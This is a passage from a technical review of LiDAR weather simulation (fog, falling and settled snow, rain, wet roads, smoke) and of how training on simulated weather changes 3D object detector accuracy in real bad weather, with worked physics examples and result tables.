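Shinde and colleagues trained the detector PV-RCNN++ on KITTI scans with each kind of fog. Its mean AP at moderate difficulty was 84.76 in strong fog made with the visibility rule and 83.34 in strong fog made with Mie theory. Because the fog was simulated, these figures show at most that the version with more fog points is slightly harder, not which version is closer to reality.

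### Comparisons with real fog

Rasshofer and colleagues tested the received-power model by recording the raw return signal in real fog at visibilities of 50, 100, 145 and 205 m and comparing it with calculated curves over the first 30 m. They report very good agreement, and attribute the remaining differences to the simplified overlap function, uneven power across the beam and the assumption of uniform fog. The published curves are in relative units, so they are better evidence for the shape of the fog's echo than for its strength compared with a car's. That relative strength determines where a point ends up. Because fog and spray vary so much within the field of view, Rasshofer and colleagues suggested recording real signals and using the model only to scale them to other conditions.

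The evidence for complete point clouds is mostly visual. Hahner and colleagues added simulated fog to a clear scene with a layout similar to a real foggy one, and showed that a similar half circle of fog points appears in both. *S2R-Bench* (2025) also presents real and simulated foggy scans side by side, using the Robo3D benchmark's method to make the fog. Pictures can reveal gross errors, such as fog points in the wrong place, but it is hard to judge from them whether a scan has the right number of points at each distance. In 440 judgements collected by Mohamed and Huang, human viewers preferred the pair's fog to an established alternative 93% of the time, but they were comparing camera images rather than point clouds.

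If a detector scores higher in real fog after training with the simulation, that is at best indirect evidence that the simulated fog is realistic, because training with cruder noise can also make a network more robust.

Measurements suggest that the published settings do not transfer to other sensors. In the chamber tests by Montalban and colleagues, the Ouster recorded many false points in front of the board 23 m away, and the Cepton recorded almost none. The algorithm would produce none for either sensor until visibility fell to about 25 m. In natural fog in Darmstadt, the Blickfeld's false points lay mostly where the simulation puts them, but nearly all of the Ouster's were much closer to the sensor, and the Velodyne VLP-16 had hardly any. The equations apply to any LiDAR dataset, as Hahner and colleagues say of their method, but each sensor needs its own β₀, overlap and noise floor.

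STF's chamber recordings allow a stricter test because they show the same street scenes in clear air and at visibilities of about 30, 40 and 50 m. A tester could add simulated fog to the clear recordings and compare the lost points, fog points and their intensities in each distance band with those in the real foggy recordings. The chamber is only about 30 m long, so by the calculation above the algorithm should produce no fog points there at 40 or 50 m visibility. Any that appear in the real scans at those visibilities would be evidence against its settings. Open roads need a separate check, in which a parked car records the same view before and during natural fog. Hahner's software includes a script that extracts fog points from STF, but it is only a starting point for this check because its output also includes echoes from solid objects close to the car.

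## Adding synthetic snow, rain and wet roads

Fog droplets are so numerous that a simulator can treat them as a continuous haze, but snowflakes are too sparse for this. The first 5 m of a LiDAR beam, where backscatter is strongest, enclose about 0.3 litres of air if the beam widens by 3 milliradians. In fog with 20 droplets per cubic centimetre, that volume holds about 6,000 droplets, so neighbouring beams all receive nearly the same backscatter. In snow with an assumed 500 flakes per cubic metre, it holds 0.15 flakes on average. About six beams in seven therefore hit no flake in that stretch, and the rest hit at least one that is large enough to return its own echo. Kurup and Bos describe falling flakes as diffuse solid objects, often smaller than the beam's cross-section. A haze with the same average effect would weaken every beam slightly but would not produce the scattered single points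 seen in real snowy scans.

### Sampling the flakes

The snowfall simulation by Hahner and colleagues uses the received-power model from their fog work but models snow as individual spheres instead of a haze. For each scan, the program does the following.

1. Undo the correction that the Velodyne sensor applies to its intensities, using the factory calibration of each laser.
2. For each laser channel, scatter flakes at random over a flat disc with a radius of 120 m, without letting any two overlap. The snowfall rate, from 0 to 2.5 mm of melted water an hour, determines how many there are and how their diameters are distributed.
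3. For each point in the channel, find the flakes that lie inside the beam between the sensor and the object. If there are none, leave the point unchanged.
4. Work out what share of the beam's width each flake blocks, allowing for flakes that hide behind others. The object receives the rest.
5. Add up the echoes from the flakes and the object.
6. Put the point at the highest peak of the sum and restore the intensity correction.

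Each echo has a peak of

C × ρ × (θ/Θ) / R²

where C is a constant for the sensor and its pulse, ρ is the reflectivity of the flake or object, R is its distance, θ is the angle of the beam it covers and Θ is the whole beam angle, 0.003 radians. (The formula leaves out the overlap factor, which matters only close to the sensor.)

The snow simulation uses a pulse width of 10 nanoseconds, half that of the fog simulation for the same dataset. Each echo is therefore 3 m long and peaks 1.5 m behind its leading edge. The program subtracts this 1.5 m, which the fog version does not do for its fog points. Because the echoes are long, those from flakes close together overlap and add up. Two flakes half a metre apart that return equal echoes produce a combined peak 1.87 times as high as either alone.

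### One beam, one flake and one car

Suppose a snowflake 4 mm across is 10 m from the sensor, and a car is 30 m from the sensor in the same beam. The flake has a reflectivity of 0.9, as in the published settings, and the car's paint has an assumed reflectivity of 0.2.

At 10 m the beam is 30 mm wide, so the flake blocks 4/30 of it, or 13%, and 87% reaches the car. Leaving out C, the flake's echo is 0.9 × 0.133 / 10² = 0.00120 and the car's is 0.2 × 0.867 / 30² = 0.00019. The echoes are 20 m apart and do not overlap. The flake's echo is about six times as high, so the sensor records a weather point at 10 m and misses the car. If the same flake were 20 m away, it would block 7% of the beam and its echo would be only 0.7 times as high as the car's. The point would stay on the car, with 93% of its clear-weather intensity.

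This result depends heavily on working in two dimensions. A real beam has a height as well as a width, and a flake 4 mm across covers only (4/30)², or 1.8%, of a round beam 30 mm wide. The next table repeats the calculation with that share, and then with the lower reflectivity of a smooth ice sphere.

| Share of the beam | Flake reflectivity | Flake's echo divided by the car's | Greatest distance at which the flake hides the car |
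|---|---|---|---|
| By width, 13% | 0.9 | 6.2 | 18 m |
| By area, 1.8% | 0.9 | 0.73 | 9 m |
| By area, 1.8% | 0.018 | 0.015 | 3.5 m |

Measurements of real snow favour the area calculation with bright flakes, although the comparison is rough because sensors use different intensity scales. *Generalizing Unsupervised Lidar Odometry Model from Normal to Snowy Weather Conditions* (2025) found that the points caused by real flakes mostly had intensities between 0 and 2. On a sensor that corrects for distance and gives a perfectly white surface an intensity of 100, the flake at 10 m would have an intensity of 12 in the first row, 1.6 in the second and 0.03 in the third.

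Putting the published reflectivities straight into the formula would make a snowflake almost three million times as reflective as a car, because Hahner and colleagues keep the tiny value from their fog simulation, 10⁻⁶/π, for solid objects. The printed algorithm seems to avoid this by giving flakes a separate sensor constant, derived from 90% of the maximum intensity. The relative brightness of flakes and cars therefore depends on how one Velodyne model scales its intensities, and has to be set again for any other sensor.

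The size of the flakes is also uncertain. Meteorologists usually give the diameter of the drop that a flake would melt into. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025), which uses a similar ray-traced simulation, multiplies these diameters by a factor of 1 to 5, with low values for wet, compact snow and high ones for dry, branched flakes. With a factor of 3, a flake blocks three times as much of the beam's width and nine times as much of its area. Two snowfalls with the same rate in millimetres an hour can therefore affect a LiDAR very differently.

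### Wet roads

Roads are often wet when it snows. Hahner and colleagues found that wetness was the main reason for missing points on the road surface in STF, so they simulate it separately. A film of water on the asphalt reflects much of the light forwards, away from the car.

Their program fits a plane to the ground and calculates the angle at which each beam strikes it. It estimates the dry reflectivity from the recorded intensity, then uses the Fresnel equations, which give the share of light that a water surface reflects or lets through at each angle. Some light passes through the film, scatters off the asphalt and escapes back through the water. Some bounces several times between the asphalt and the underside of the water surface first. Adding up all these paths gives

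wet echo / dry echo = T² / (1 − ρR)

where R is the share that the water surface reflects, T = 1 − R is the share it lets through and ρ is the reflectivity of the asphalt. The table applies this to a sensor 1.8 m above the road and asphalt with a reflectivity of 0.2. R depends on the polarisation of the laser, which the manufacturer does not publish, so the calculation uses the more favourable polarisation, as Hahner and colleagues do.

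| Distance to the road surface | Reflected away by the water | Echo left, compared with a dry road |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4% | 93% |
| 10 m | 23% | 63% |
| 20 m | 48% | 30% |
| 30 m | 62% | 17% |
| 50 m | 75% | 7% |

(The printed algorithm also divides the wet reflectivity by the cosine of the angle of incidence. Taken literally, that would make a flooded road brighter than a dry one at these angles, so the table leaves it out.)

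Asphalt is rough, and shallow water only fills its hollows. The program therefore mixes the dry and wet values according to the water depth, which it picks at random between 0.1 and 1.2 mm. At 1.2 mm, the water covers the surface completely. The program removes any ground point whose new intensity is below the sensor's noise floor. Distant road points disappear first because their dry echoes are already faint and the water weakens them most.

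The program counts every point within half a metre of the fitted plane as ground, including points on tyres, bumpers and a pedestrian's lower legs. It treats these upright surfaces as horizontal and covered with water, so at 20 m it could remove 70% of the echo from a person's shins. This is easy to avoid in training data because the object boxes are known, and the program can be changed so that it doesn't count points inside them as ground.

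### LISA

Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021) describe a simulator for rain, snow and fog in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*. They built it partly because they found the STF team's fog model unphysical. That model adds the sensor's gain to the echo instead of multiplying by it, so a surface that returned no light could still count as detected.

LISA divides the particles by size. It calculates the average attenuation from all of them with Mie theory:

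α = (π/4) ∫ D² Q(D) N(D) dD

N(D) is the number of particles of diameter D in a cubic metre of air, and Q(D) is the light a particle removes from the beam divided by the light that falls on its cross-section. For rain, N(D) follows the Marshall–Palmer distribution, in which small drops are far more common than large ones and heavier rain contains more large drops.

Particles over 50 micrometres across can also return their own echoes. LISA samples these particles at random, which makes it a Monte Carlo method. For each point in the clear scan, it does the following.

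1. Calculate the volume of the beam up to the object and the number of large particles to expect in it.
2. Draw a distance, a diameter and a reflectivity for each particle. More particles lie far away because the beam is wider there.
3. Calculate the object's echo, ρ exp(−2αR)/R², and each particle's echo, which is also multiplied by the share of the beam's area it covers.
4. If the object's echo and the strongest particle's echo are both below the detection threshold, delete the point.
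5. Otherwise, if the particle's echo is stronger, move the point to the particle.
6. Otherwise keep the point, reduce its intensity and add a random error to its range, which grows as the echo weakens.

(The printed formula in the second step multiplies the object's distance by r to the power −1/3, with r between 0 and 1, which would put every particle behind the object. The exponent should be 1/3.)

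Kilic and colleagues simulate snow in the same way as rain, but with a different distribution of particle sizes. For fog, they use a shorter version of the method without random particles. This simulated fog can dim, blur or delete points, but it cannot produce the half circle of false points that appears around the car in real foggy scans.

| | Hahner and colleagues' snow | LISA's snow |
|---|---|---|
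| Flakes | Sampled once for each laser channel | Sampled again for each point |
| Share of the beam blocked | By width | By area |
| Attenuation | Only in beams that hit a flake | In every beam, increasing with distance |
| Neighbouring flakes | Their echoes add up | Only the strongest counts |
| Reflectivity of a flake | 0.9 | About 0.02, if the formula for drops is applied to ice |
| Can a point disappear? | Only on wet ground | Yes |
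| Error in range | None | Grows as the echo weakens |

Hahner and colleagues consider their treatment of attenuation more realistic because flakes affect some beams and miss others. This difference matters most close to the car. With 500 flakes per cubic metre, a beam contains about 32 flakes by the time it reaches 30 m, so nearly every distant point loses some light and using an average becomes reasonable. LISA probably overestimates the average attenuation for snow. In Mie theory, large particles remove about twice as much light as they block, because the theory also counts light that bends slightly around their edges as lost. Around a flake 2 mm across, light bends by much less than the width of a LiDAR beam, so most of it would still reach the object.

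LISA's detection threshold is a more serious problem. LISA sets it to the strength of the echo from a surface of 90% reflectivity at the sensor's maximum range, which is 120 m for KITTI. A surface with a recorded reflectivity of 20% therefore disappears beyond 57 m, even if α is zero. Clear scans contain such points, so LISA can delete parts of distant cars in weather that should not affect them. Running LISA with a rain rate close to zero and counting the missing points would show how many it wrongly deletes. Fitting the threshold to the faintest points in the clear scans would avoid the problem.

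### Learning the intensities

Physical simulators need constants that manufacturers keep secret. A neural network can instead learn from real scans how snow changes intensities. *ReaLiTy and LADS* combines the two approaches. The physical simulator LISA first moves and deletes points in a clear scan, and a neural network then gives the remaining points new intensities.

The network is a cycle-consistent GAN, which learns to translate between two sets of images without matched pairs. One generator turns clear-weather intensities into snowy ones, and another turns them back. For each direction, a discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and its output is used to train the generator. The training also penalises any difference between the original image and the result of passing it through both generators, because otherwise the generator could produce a convincing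 snowy scene unrelated to its input.

The scans enter the network as range images, which lay out the points in a grid by laser channel and horizontal angle. Each pixel holds the distance, the angle at which the beam hit the surface and the reflectance of the material. A third penalty keeps the generated intensity close to a physical estimate:

I = (reflectance × cos(angle) / R) × exp(−2αR)

*Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on an earlier version of the method from the same group. That version takes the reflectances from a NASA spectral library and assigns one material to each object class, such as asphalt to roads and wood to trees. Its drawbacks are that it needs a class label for every point and that the penalty pulls black and white cars towards the same brightness.

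The value of α needs checking before anyone reuses the code. Anand and colleagues calculate it as 1.45 times the precipitation rate to the power 0.64, with a rate of 30 mm an hour, which is twelve times the top of the usual range for snowfall. The formula comes from measurements of rain and gives decibels per kilometre, a unit they do not mention. The correct conversion gives 0.0029 per metre, which leaves 84% of the echo from a car 30 m away. Without a conversion, α would be 12.8 per metre and the physical estimate would be practically zero everywhere.

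The network learns what snow looks like from CADC, which has no clear-weather scans, so it cannot separate the effect of snow from the way the CADC sensor normally records intensity. The converted scans therefore reflect both the snow and the sensor, which is convenient for a developer whose car carries the same sensor. For anyone else, the "snowy" intensities are partly those of a different LiDAR.

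The resulting dataset suite, LADS, includes snowy and rainy versions of SemanticKITTI, the nuScenes scans with labelled points, and the simulated dataset VoxelScape. Every converted scan keeps its original name and format, so the existing labels can be used directly.

### Generating whole scans

Other networks generate the entire point cloud. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *WeatherGen*, use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from scans step by step and can then turn pure noise into a new scan. They first trained it on clear scans altered by a simple weather model with some learnable parts, then fine-tuned it on real snow, fog and rain from STF. *Adverse Weather Conditions Augmentation of LiDAR Scenes with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) applies a related generator to the same problem.

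A scan generated from noise comes without bounding boxes, so Wu and colleagues had to label theirs by hand and produced 256 labelled scans for each kind of weather. A program that alters an existing scan keeps that scan's labels. Annotators can also label only what they recognise, so if the generator renders a car too faintly for them to see, the detector is trained to treat that spot as empty.

Smoke needs a different approach because it rises and swirls in plumes. In *Physically-Based LiDAR Smoke Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026), Zheng, Guo and colleagues solve the equations of fluid flow on a grid in the game engine Unity to compute the smoke's density, temperature and movement over time. They represent the smoke as small spheres and trace LiDAR rays into it. Each ray that hits a sphere yields a smoke point with a fixed probability, 17% in their experiments, so the sensor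 model is much cruder than the fluid model. They insert the plume into clear scans from the Waymo dataset using range images, so that the smoke hides what is behind it.

To test the result, Zheng and colleagues recorded 9,300 real scans of cars and pedestrians amid smoke from canisters. The detector CenterPoint scored 43.5 on cars in heavy smoke after training with the simulated smoke, compared with 37.9 after training with simulated fog and 34.1 with neither. But they attach every simulated plume to a vehicle, and their real recordings always have a car or a person in or near the smoke. A detector could therefore do well on this test partly by learning to expect a car wherever there is smoke. Recordings of smoke on an empty road would show whether it detects cars that aren't there.

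Zheng and colleagues also list several simulators for tyre spray, including one that combines fluid dynamics with a sensor model and one that reconstructs spray from real scans. Neither LISA nor the snowfall simulation includes spray.

### Comparisons with real rain and snow

Most tests of a simulator's realism measure its effect on a detector rather than how realistic its scans are. Kilic and colleagues took three detectors trained in clear weather and compared their vehicle detection scores on real rainy scans from Waymo with their scores on simulated rain. Besides LISA, they tested the STF fog model, with α adjusted to the rain rate, and a rain model by Goodin and colleagues.

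| Detector | Clear | Real rain | LISA | Adjusted fog model | Goodin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 58.4 | 40.0 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 10.6 |
| Part-A² | 64.1 | 48.5 | 31.8 | 58.8 | 11.9 |
| PV-RCNN | 63.9 | 42.2 | 35.4 | 57.4 | 11.7 |

LISA overestimates the loss for every detector, and the adjusted fog model underestimates it. LISA comes closer for PV-RCNN, but the fog model is clearly closer for Part-A² and marginally closer for SECOND. The test therefore doesn't support Kilic and colleagues' view, based on physical arguments, that LISA is the most accurate of the three. It doesn't refute that view either, because nobody measured the rain rate in the Waymo scans, and those scans were taken on different streets from the clear-weather ones. The simulated rain appears to average a heavy 20 mm an hour, so LISA might come closer at a lower rate. Kilic and colleagues acknowledge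 that a rigorous comparison needs scans of the same objects in natural rain and in clear weather, which no public dataset offered at the time.

*S2R-Bench* was designed to compare real and simulated bad weather directly, using data from the same 80-channel LiDAR in Beijing. It trained PointPillars on clear scans and tested the detector on cars in real snow and in simulated snow from three benchmark programs.

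| Test scans | Light snow | Moderate snow |
|---|---|---|
| Real snow | 54.05 | 58.23 |
| Dong and colleagues' program | 25.59 | 22.74 |
| MultiCorrupt | 33.20 | 33.20 |
| Robo3D | 15.09 | 18.58 |

PointPillars scores lower in all three programs' simulated snow than in real snow, but the gap probably reflects the streets more than the simulators. The detector scores exactly 33.20 in MultiCorrupt's light snow, its moderate snow and its simulated glare, and again in Robo3D's simulated glare. Four different corruptions can hardly have the same effect to two decimal places. Most likely these programs left the LiDAR scans unchanged in those tests, and 33.20 is the detector's score on the original clear scans. If so, PointPillars did over 20 points better in real snow than in clear weather, because the real snowy recordings show easier scenes. Measured from 33.20, Dong and colleagues' simulated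 snow lowers the score by 8 to 10 points and Robo3D's by 15 to 18, but the table contains no matching loss in real snow to compare them with.

Tests of the scans themselves have a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues measured the distance between generated scans and real ones from STF by comparing features extracted by a trained network. For snow, the distance was 59 for their generator and 106 for Hahner and colleagues' physical simulation. For rain, it was 86 compared with 301 for LISA, and for fog the distances were almost equal. But the generator had been fine-tuned on STF scans, so it had also learned the dataset's sensor and typical streets. Without fine-tuning, its distance from real snow was 222, about twice that of Hahner and colleagues' simulation.

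Anand and colleagues report that the snow intensities their network generated differ from CADC's by 0.27 on a scale where identical distributions score 0, while purely physical intensities differ by 10.48. However, the first figure comes from translating CADC scans into other CADC scans, and the second from simulated VoxelScape streets. When the team applied both methods to VoxelScape and trained PV-RCNN on the results, its AP for cars in real snow was 4.1 with physical intensities and 6.0 with learned ones. Better intensities evidently helped a little, but intensity was not the main problem with the simulated scans.

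Counting snow points would test simulated snow more directly than a detector's score does. Kurup and Bos cite measurements by Michaud and colleagues in which the chance of detecting a flake follows a log-normal curve with distance, rising quickly to a peak near the sensor and then falling slowly. Every falling flake in WADS has a label, so a developer could configure a simulator to match that dataset's Ouster LiDAR, then compare the number and intensity of simulated and real flakes at each distance. The streets would affect this comparison much less than they affect a detector's score, because most snow points lie close to the car.

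### Snow that has settled

Even a simulator that passed this test would show only snow in the air, not the settled snow that can add points to a car. A detector trained on simulated snowfall learns from clean cars behind flakes, but winter streets have snow-covered cars with raised, rounded outlines and bright roofs. Snow also hides kerbs and forms banks about the size of a car, which could cause false detections that training on more simulated snowfall would not prevent.

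Moving traffic stirs up fallen snow. Zhang and colleagues describe tests in Finland and Sweden in which a car with an Ouster LiDAR followed another car through loose snow. The swirling snow left gaps in the point cloud ahead of and behind the test vehicle. Simulators that scatter flakes evenly around the sensor do not reproduce this swirling snow. Hahner and colleagues show a highway scene with whirled-up snow in which only the detector trained on their simulation finds the car in front, which is encouraging but only one example.

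Snow and meltwater also collect on the sensor's window. *S2R-Bench* lists blocked sensors and snow-covered cars among the real conditions that existing benchmarks miss. A system that combines several scans can recover from falling snow much more easily than from a blocked window, because a flake in the air affects a beam once, while a blocked patch affects the same beams in scan after scan.

*Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos) describes plans for a simulator that includes settled snow. A simple version would already be possible with labelled scans. For each parked car, a program could raise the points on the bonnet and roof by a few centimetres, give them the intensity of snow and enlarge the bounding box to match. It would be harder to add snow where clean paint reflected the pulses away from the sensor. The clear scan has no points there, so the program would first have to reconstruct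 the car's surface.

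## Training detectors on simulated weather

A simulator that leaves out settled snow or puts fog points slightly too far away may still improve a detector. To test this, researchers train the same network twice, once on clear scans alone and once with simulated weather added, then test both versions in real bad weather. Dividing the gain in AP by the robustness gap gives the share of the gap that the simulation closes. In the best-known experiments, this share is about 3 to 13% in dense fog and 7 to 37% in heavy snow.

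### The training recipes

Hahner and colleagues ran every training scan through their fog simulator, whereas for snow Hahner and colleagues altered only every tenth scan.

| | Fog recipe | Snow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Scans sent to the simulator | All | One in ten |
| Severity, drawn at random | α of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 or 0.06 per metre | 0 to 2.5 mm an hour in steps of 0.5 |
| Scans that end up with fog or falling snow | About 83% | About 8% |
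| Reported score | One selected version of each network | Mean of three training runs |
| IoU threshold for cars | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The recipes differ less in how many scans contain false points than these percentages suggest. Only the thickest fog moves many points, so about one scan in six contains many fog points, while one in twelve contains snowflakes. The main difference is that the fog recipe changes the intensities in most scans. The published results don't show which proportion of altered scans works best, because the weather, the simulator and the scoring also differ.

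Both recipes train the networks from scratch. For fog, Hahner and colleagues also tried fine-tuning networks already trained on KITTI. These networks learned faster but performed no better in the end.

The fog experiments select each network's final version by its score on clear validation scans. This keeps real fog out of the selection but doesn't account for robustness. Two versions can score equally in clear weather and several points apart in fog, and this rule may pick the worse one. A better compromise is to validate on clear scans both with and without simulated fog. The validation fog should come from a different simulator than the training fog, because otherwise the selection favours networks that have learned the training simulator's quirks.

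At α = 0.06 the fog simulator moves every point beyond about 39 m, so a car at 50 m keeps its labelled box but loses all its points. Training on such boxes rewards the detector for guessing, so it is safer to drop them. Standard training code also pastes labelled cars from other scans into the current one. The fog has to be added after this step, or the pasted cars will have no fog applied to them.

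### Gains in real fog

The next table gives AP for cars of moderate difficulty in STF's dense fog. The older fog model is STF's own, which was fitted to chamber measurements.

| Detector | Clear-trained | Older fog model | Hahner and colleagues' fog | Gain over clear-trained | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 46.00 | 46.60 | 47.38 | 1.4 | 4% |
| PointRCNN | 45.03 | 47.02 | 47.99 | 3.0 | 9% |
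| SECOND | 42.99 | 43.58 | 44.01 | 1.0 | 3% |
| Part-A² | 38.15 | 41.63 | 42.75 | 4.6 | 13% |
| PointPillars | 35.23 | 38.16 | 39.14 | 3.9 | 10% |

All five detectors improve, by 2.8 points on average, but the average gap is 34 points. The two that did worst in fog gain the most. PointPillars with fog training still scores almost 7 points below PV-RCNN without it, so the choice of detector matters more than the augmentation.

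Despite its faults, the older model produces an average gain of 1.9 points, more than two thirds of the newer simulation's gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on some kind of disturbed scan, and the better physics adds about 0.9 points.

Fog training helps little in light fog, where the average gain is 0.4 points and two of the detectors get slightly worse. In clear weather, it changes the average AP by at most 0.1 points at the loose IoU threshold. The snow experiments also tested fog-trained detectors, but at the strict threshold, where fog training lowered clear-weather AP by 0.7 points on average and by 2.0 for PV-RCNN. Fog training may therefore make the boxes a little less exact, which would not show up at the loose threshold.

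In dense fog, pedestrian AP rises by 5.1 points for PointRCNN, 4.2 for PointPillars and 1.7 for SECOND, but falls by 1.3 for PV-RCNN and 1.0 for Part-A². The simulation that helps PV-RCNN find cars may therefore not help it find pedestrians. For cyclists, PV-RCNN gains 3.3 points and SECOND 2.0, while the other three hardly change. These gains mean little because the test set has only 28 cyclists.

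### Noise and an attempt to repeat the result

Training the same network twice gives different scores because the starting weights and the order of the scans are random. The fog results don't include a measure of this variation. A standard deviation of 1 point per run is plausible, since scores for the same architecture differed by up to two points between the fog and snow papers. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The gains for PV-RCNN and SECOND are no larger than that, so they could be chance, while Part-A²'s gain is more than three times that size. The average gain over five detectors would have a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, so random variation would be unlikely to explain an average gain of 2.8 points.

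Wu and colleagues retrained PointPillars on STF with several simulators to compare them with their own generated scans. The version trained on clear weather scored 35.98 on cars in dense fog, close to the original 35.23. The version trained with Hahner and colleagues' fog scored 35.94, so the original gain of 3.9 points was not reproduced. Training with the snow simulation raised the score in fog to 41.03, and training with LISA raised it to 38.21.

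Under the same assumption about random variation, two measurements of a gain would differ by as much as 4 points only about once in twenty attempts. A difference in the recipe, such as the share of scans altered or the scaling of intensities, is at least as likely an explanation as chance. Either way, the size of the gain from fog simulation is uncertain even for one detector on one test set. It is also odd that simulated snow prepares a detector for fog better than simulated fog does. Perhaps training on scattered false points helps more than training on dimmed intensities, whatever weather they are meant to represent.

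Wu and colleagues' generated scans gave the best result, 42.14, although they replaced only 256 of the 3,469 clear training scans. However, the generator had been fine-tuned on STF, so the detector benefited indirectly from real bad-weather data, while the other simulators had only clear scans to work with. The result is a fair argument for using a few real bad-weather scans where they exist, but it does not show that a learned generator outperforms physics-based simulation without them.

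### Gains in snow

The snow experiments are more reliable because each score is the average of three runs. The table shows AP for cars of moderate difficulty in STF's heavy snow, and the last column gives results for training with simulated snow and wet roads together.

| Detector | Clear-trained | Snow | Snow and wet road | LISA snow | Fog | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 39.69 | 41.61 | 41.79 | 39.21 | 38.19 | 37% |
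| Voxel R-CNN | 39.47 | 41.20 | 40.76 | 39.06 | 40.06 | 23% |
| CenterPoint | 38.68 | 39.81 | 40.14 | 38.11 | 38.82 | 27% |
| PointRCNN | 36.68 | 37.59 | 37.51 | 36.68 | 36.56 | 16% |
| Part-A² | 36.59 | 37.73 | 37.52 | 37.12 | 35.98 | 15% |
| SECOND | 36.08 | 36.83 | 37.03 | 35.90 | 36.08 | 16% |
| PointPillars | 30.85 | 32.94 | 31.38 | 28.70 | 30.39 | 7% |

PV-RCNN gains 2.1 points, which is 37% of its gap and a far larger share than any detector recovers in fog, but the gap is only 5.7 points. Training with both simulated snow and simulated wet roads adds an average of 1.2 points across the seven detectors.

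Simulating falling snow accounts for most of the benefit. Snow alone adds 1.4 points on average, slightly more than snow and wet roads together, while wet roads alone add 0.6. For PointPillars, adding wet roads to the snow cuts the gain from 2.1 points to 0.5. Hahner and colleagues present the full simulation as their main result, but a team using PointPillars would do better with snow alone.

PV-RCNN improves most close to the car. Its AP rises by 3.3 points within 30 m, which recovers 46% of the loss at that distance, and by 1.0 point between 30 and 50 m, which recovers 16%. Most flakes that cause false points are near the sensor, so this pattern is consistent with the detector having learned to ignore those points.

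Training PointPillars on simulated snowflakes also improves it by 1.0 point in clear weather, half the gain in heavy snow, so some of the benefit is not specific to snow. Any augmentation that adds variety to a small training set may have this effect. Comparing the simulation with a generic disturbance, such as randomly deleting and moving the same number of points, would show how much the weather simulation itself contributes.

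Fog simulation does not help in snow. It lowers AP by 0.3 points on average and by 1.5 for PV-RCNN. LISA's simulated snow, which Hahner and colleagues applied with the same settings as their own simulation, lowers the average by 0.5 points and PointPillars' score by 2.2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test with PointPillars at the same strict threshold, their results again differed. Fog simulation raised the score in heavy snow from 28.07 to 30.03, and LISA raised it to 28.22.

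LISA does better in rain, which Kilic and colleagues mainly designed it for. They retrained three detectors with simulated rain and tested how well they detected vehicles in real rainy scans from Waymo. LISA raised the score by 5.7 points for SECOND, 2.8 for PV-RCNN and 2.3 for Part-A². The rain model by Goodin and colleagues is plainly too severe, yet it raised PV-RCNN's score by 4.5 points, more than LISA did, while lowering Part-A²'s by 14. Because a simulator's effect can vary this much between detectors, judging its realism by one detector's gain is risky.

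### Why most of the fog gap remains

After fog training, the five detectors still score about 31 points lower in dense fog than those trained on clear weather do in clear weather. Training can't prevent part of this loss because, although a detector can learn to ignore false points, it can't find a car that returned no echo. The rest may come from faults in the simulation.

Ikeda and colleagues measured the light a LiDAR received in fog they had produced. In the densest fog, a LiDAR that outputs a single return would have discarded two thirds of the car echoes that three returns would have kept. Even in the mildest fog, 13% of the rays aimed at a car had no echo from it among the three strongest. A network that reads only points cannot recover those missing echoes.

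Hahner and colleagues also tested the clear-trained detectors in dense fog after filtering out points that did not appear in both the strongest and the last returns, since such points are probably fog. AP rose by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, which suggests that false points did not cause most of the loss. This is weak evidence, though, because the filter misses fog points that appear in both returns.

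There is also evidence against the simulation. It keeps objects visible at distances where chamber measurements found no visible objects, and it assumes uniform fog. Replacing the older model with better physics improved the scores, so further improvements to the simulation might raise them more.

Training on real fog from the same sensor would separate the two causes. After training on simulated fog, PointPillars still has about 35 points left to recover. If training on real foggy scans raised its score from 39 to 50, faults in the simulation would account for at least 11 of the 35 points. STF has only 1,732 scans in light and dense fog, and some would have to be held out for a fair test. In a similar comparison for snow using CADC+, training on real snowy scans recovered only about a third of the loss.

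Three cheaper tests would narrow the answer for fog:

- Train and test a detector in the same simulated fog. The simulation then matches the test exactly, so whatever loss remains comes mainly from missing information.
- Count the labelled cars in STF's dense fog that contain no LiDAR points. If 30% of the cars are empty, recall for a detector that doesn't guess stops at 70%, and AP can't exceed 70.
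- Give one detector the full light curves in Ikeda and colleagues' dataset and another the points extracted from them. The difference would show how much the sensor's own processing discards. The dataset already has 10,719 boxes, and Ikeda and colleagues plan to publish detection results later.

The second test would still understate the problem, because cars that the fog hid from both the camera and the LiDAR probably have no box.

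### Training on real snow

*ReaLiTy and LADS* reports much larger gains from simulated snow. It trains PV-RCNN on various mixtures of scans and tests it on real snowy scans from CADC. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.7.

| Training scans | Cars, starting from KITTI | Cars, starting from nuScenes | Pedestrians, starting from KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 clear | 6.8 | 5.9 | 11.2 |
| 4,000 with simulated snow | 28.4 | 26.4 | 25.8 |
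| 2,000 clear, 2,000 from CADC | 32.6 | 29.1 | 27.4 |
| 2,000 with simulated snow, 2,000 from CADC | 39.5 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| 4,000 from CADC | 47.9 | 47.9 | 41.6 |

Most of the 41-point gap between clear KITTI scans and real CADC scans can't be due to snow, even though simulated snow appears to recover more than half of it. In the CADC+ experiment, which used the same sensor in the same city, the clear-trained detector lost only 9.4 points. The remaining 30 or so must come mainly from differences in LiDAR, mounting, streets and vehicles. The number of laser channels is not the main cause, since the nuScenes LiDAR has 32 channels, like CADC's, and its clear scans give an even lower score than KITTI's.

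The simulated snow also has traits of CADC's sensor, because the neural network learned the snow's intensities from CADC. To isolate the effect of snow, the team would have to convert clear scans to the CADC sensor without adding any weather. The clear half of CADC+ now provides the scans to train that conversion.

The mixed rows are more useful to a developer who already has some real snowy data. Adding scans with simulated snow to 2,000 real scans gives 39.5, almost 7 points more than adding clear scans, but adding another 2,000 real scans instead gives 47.9. The experiment has no run with 2,000 real scans alone, so the simulated scans may add nothing and only do less harm than the clear ones. CADC's own scans also have an advantage because all its drives took place on three days in one area.

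### Learning from a clear-weather teacher

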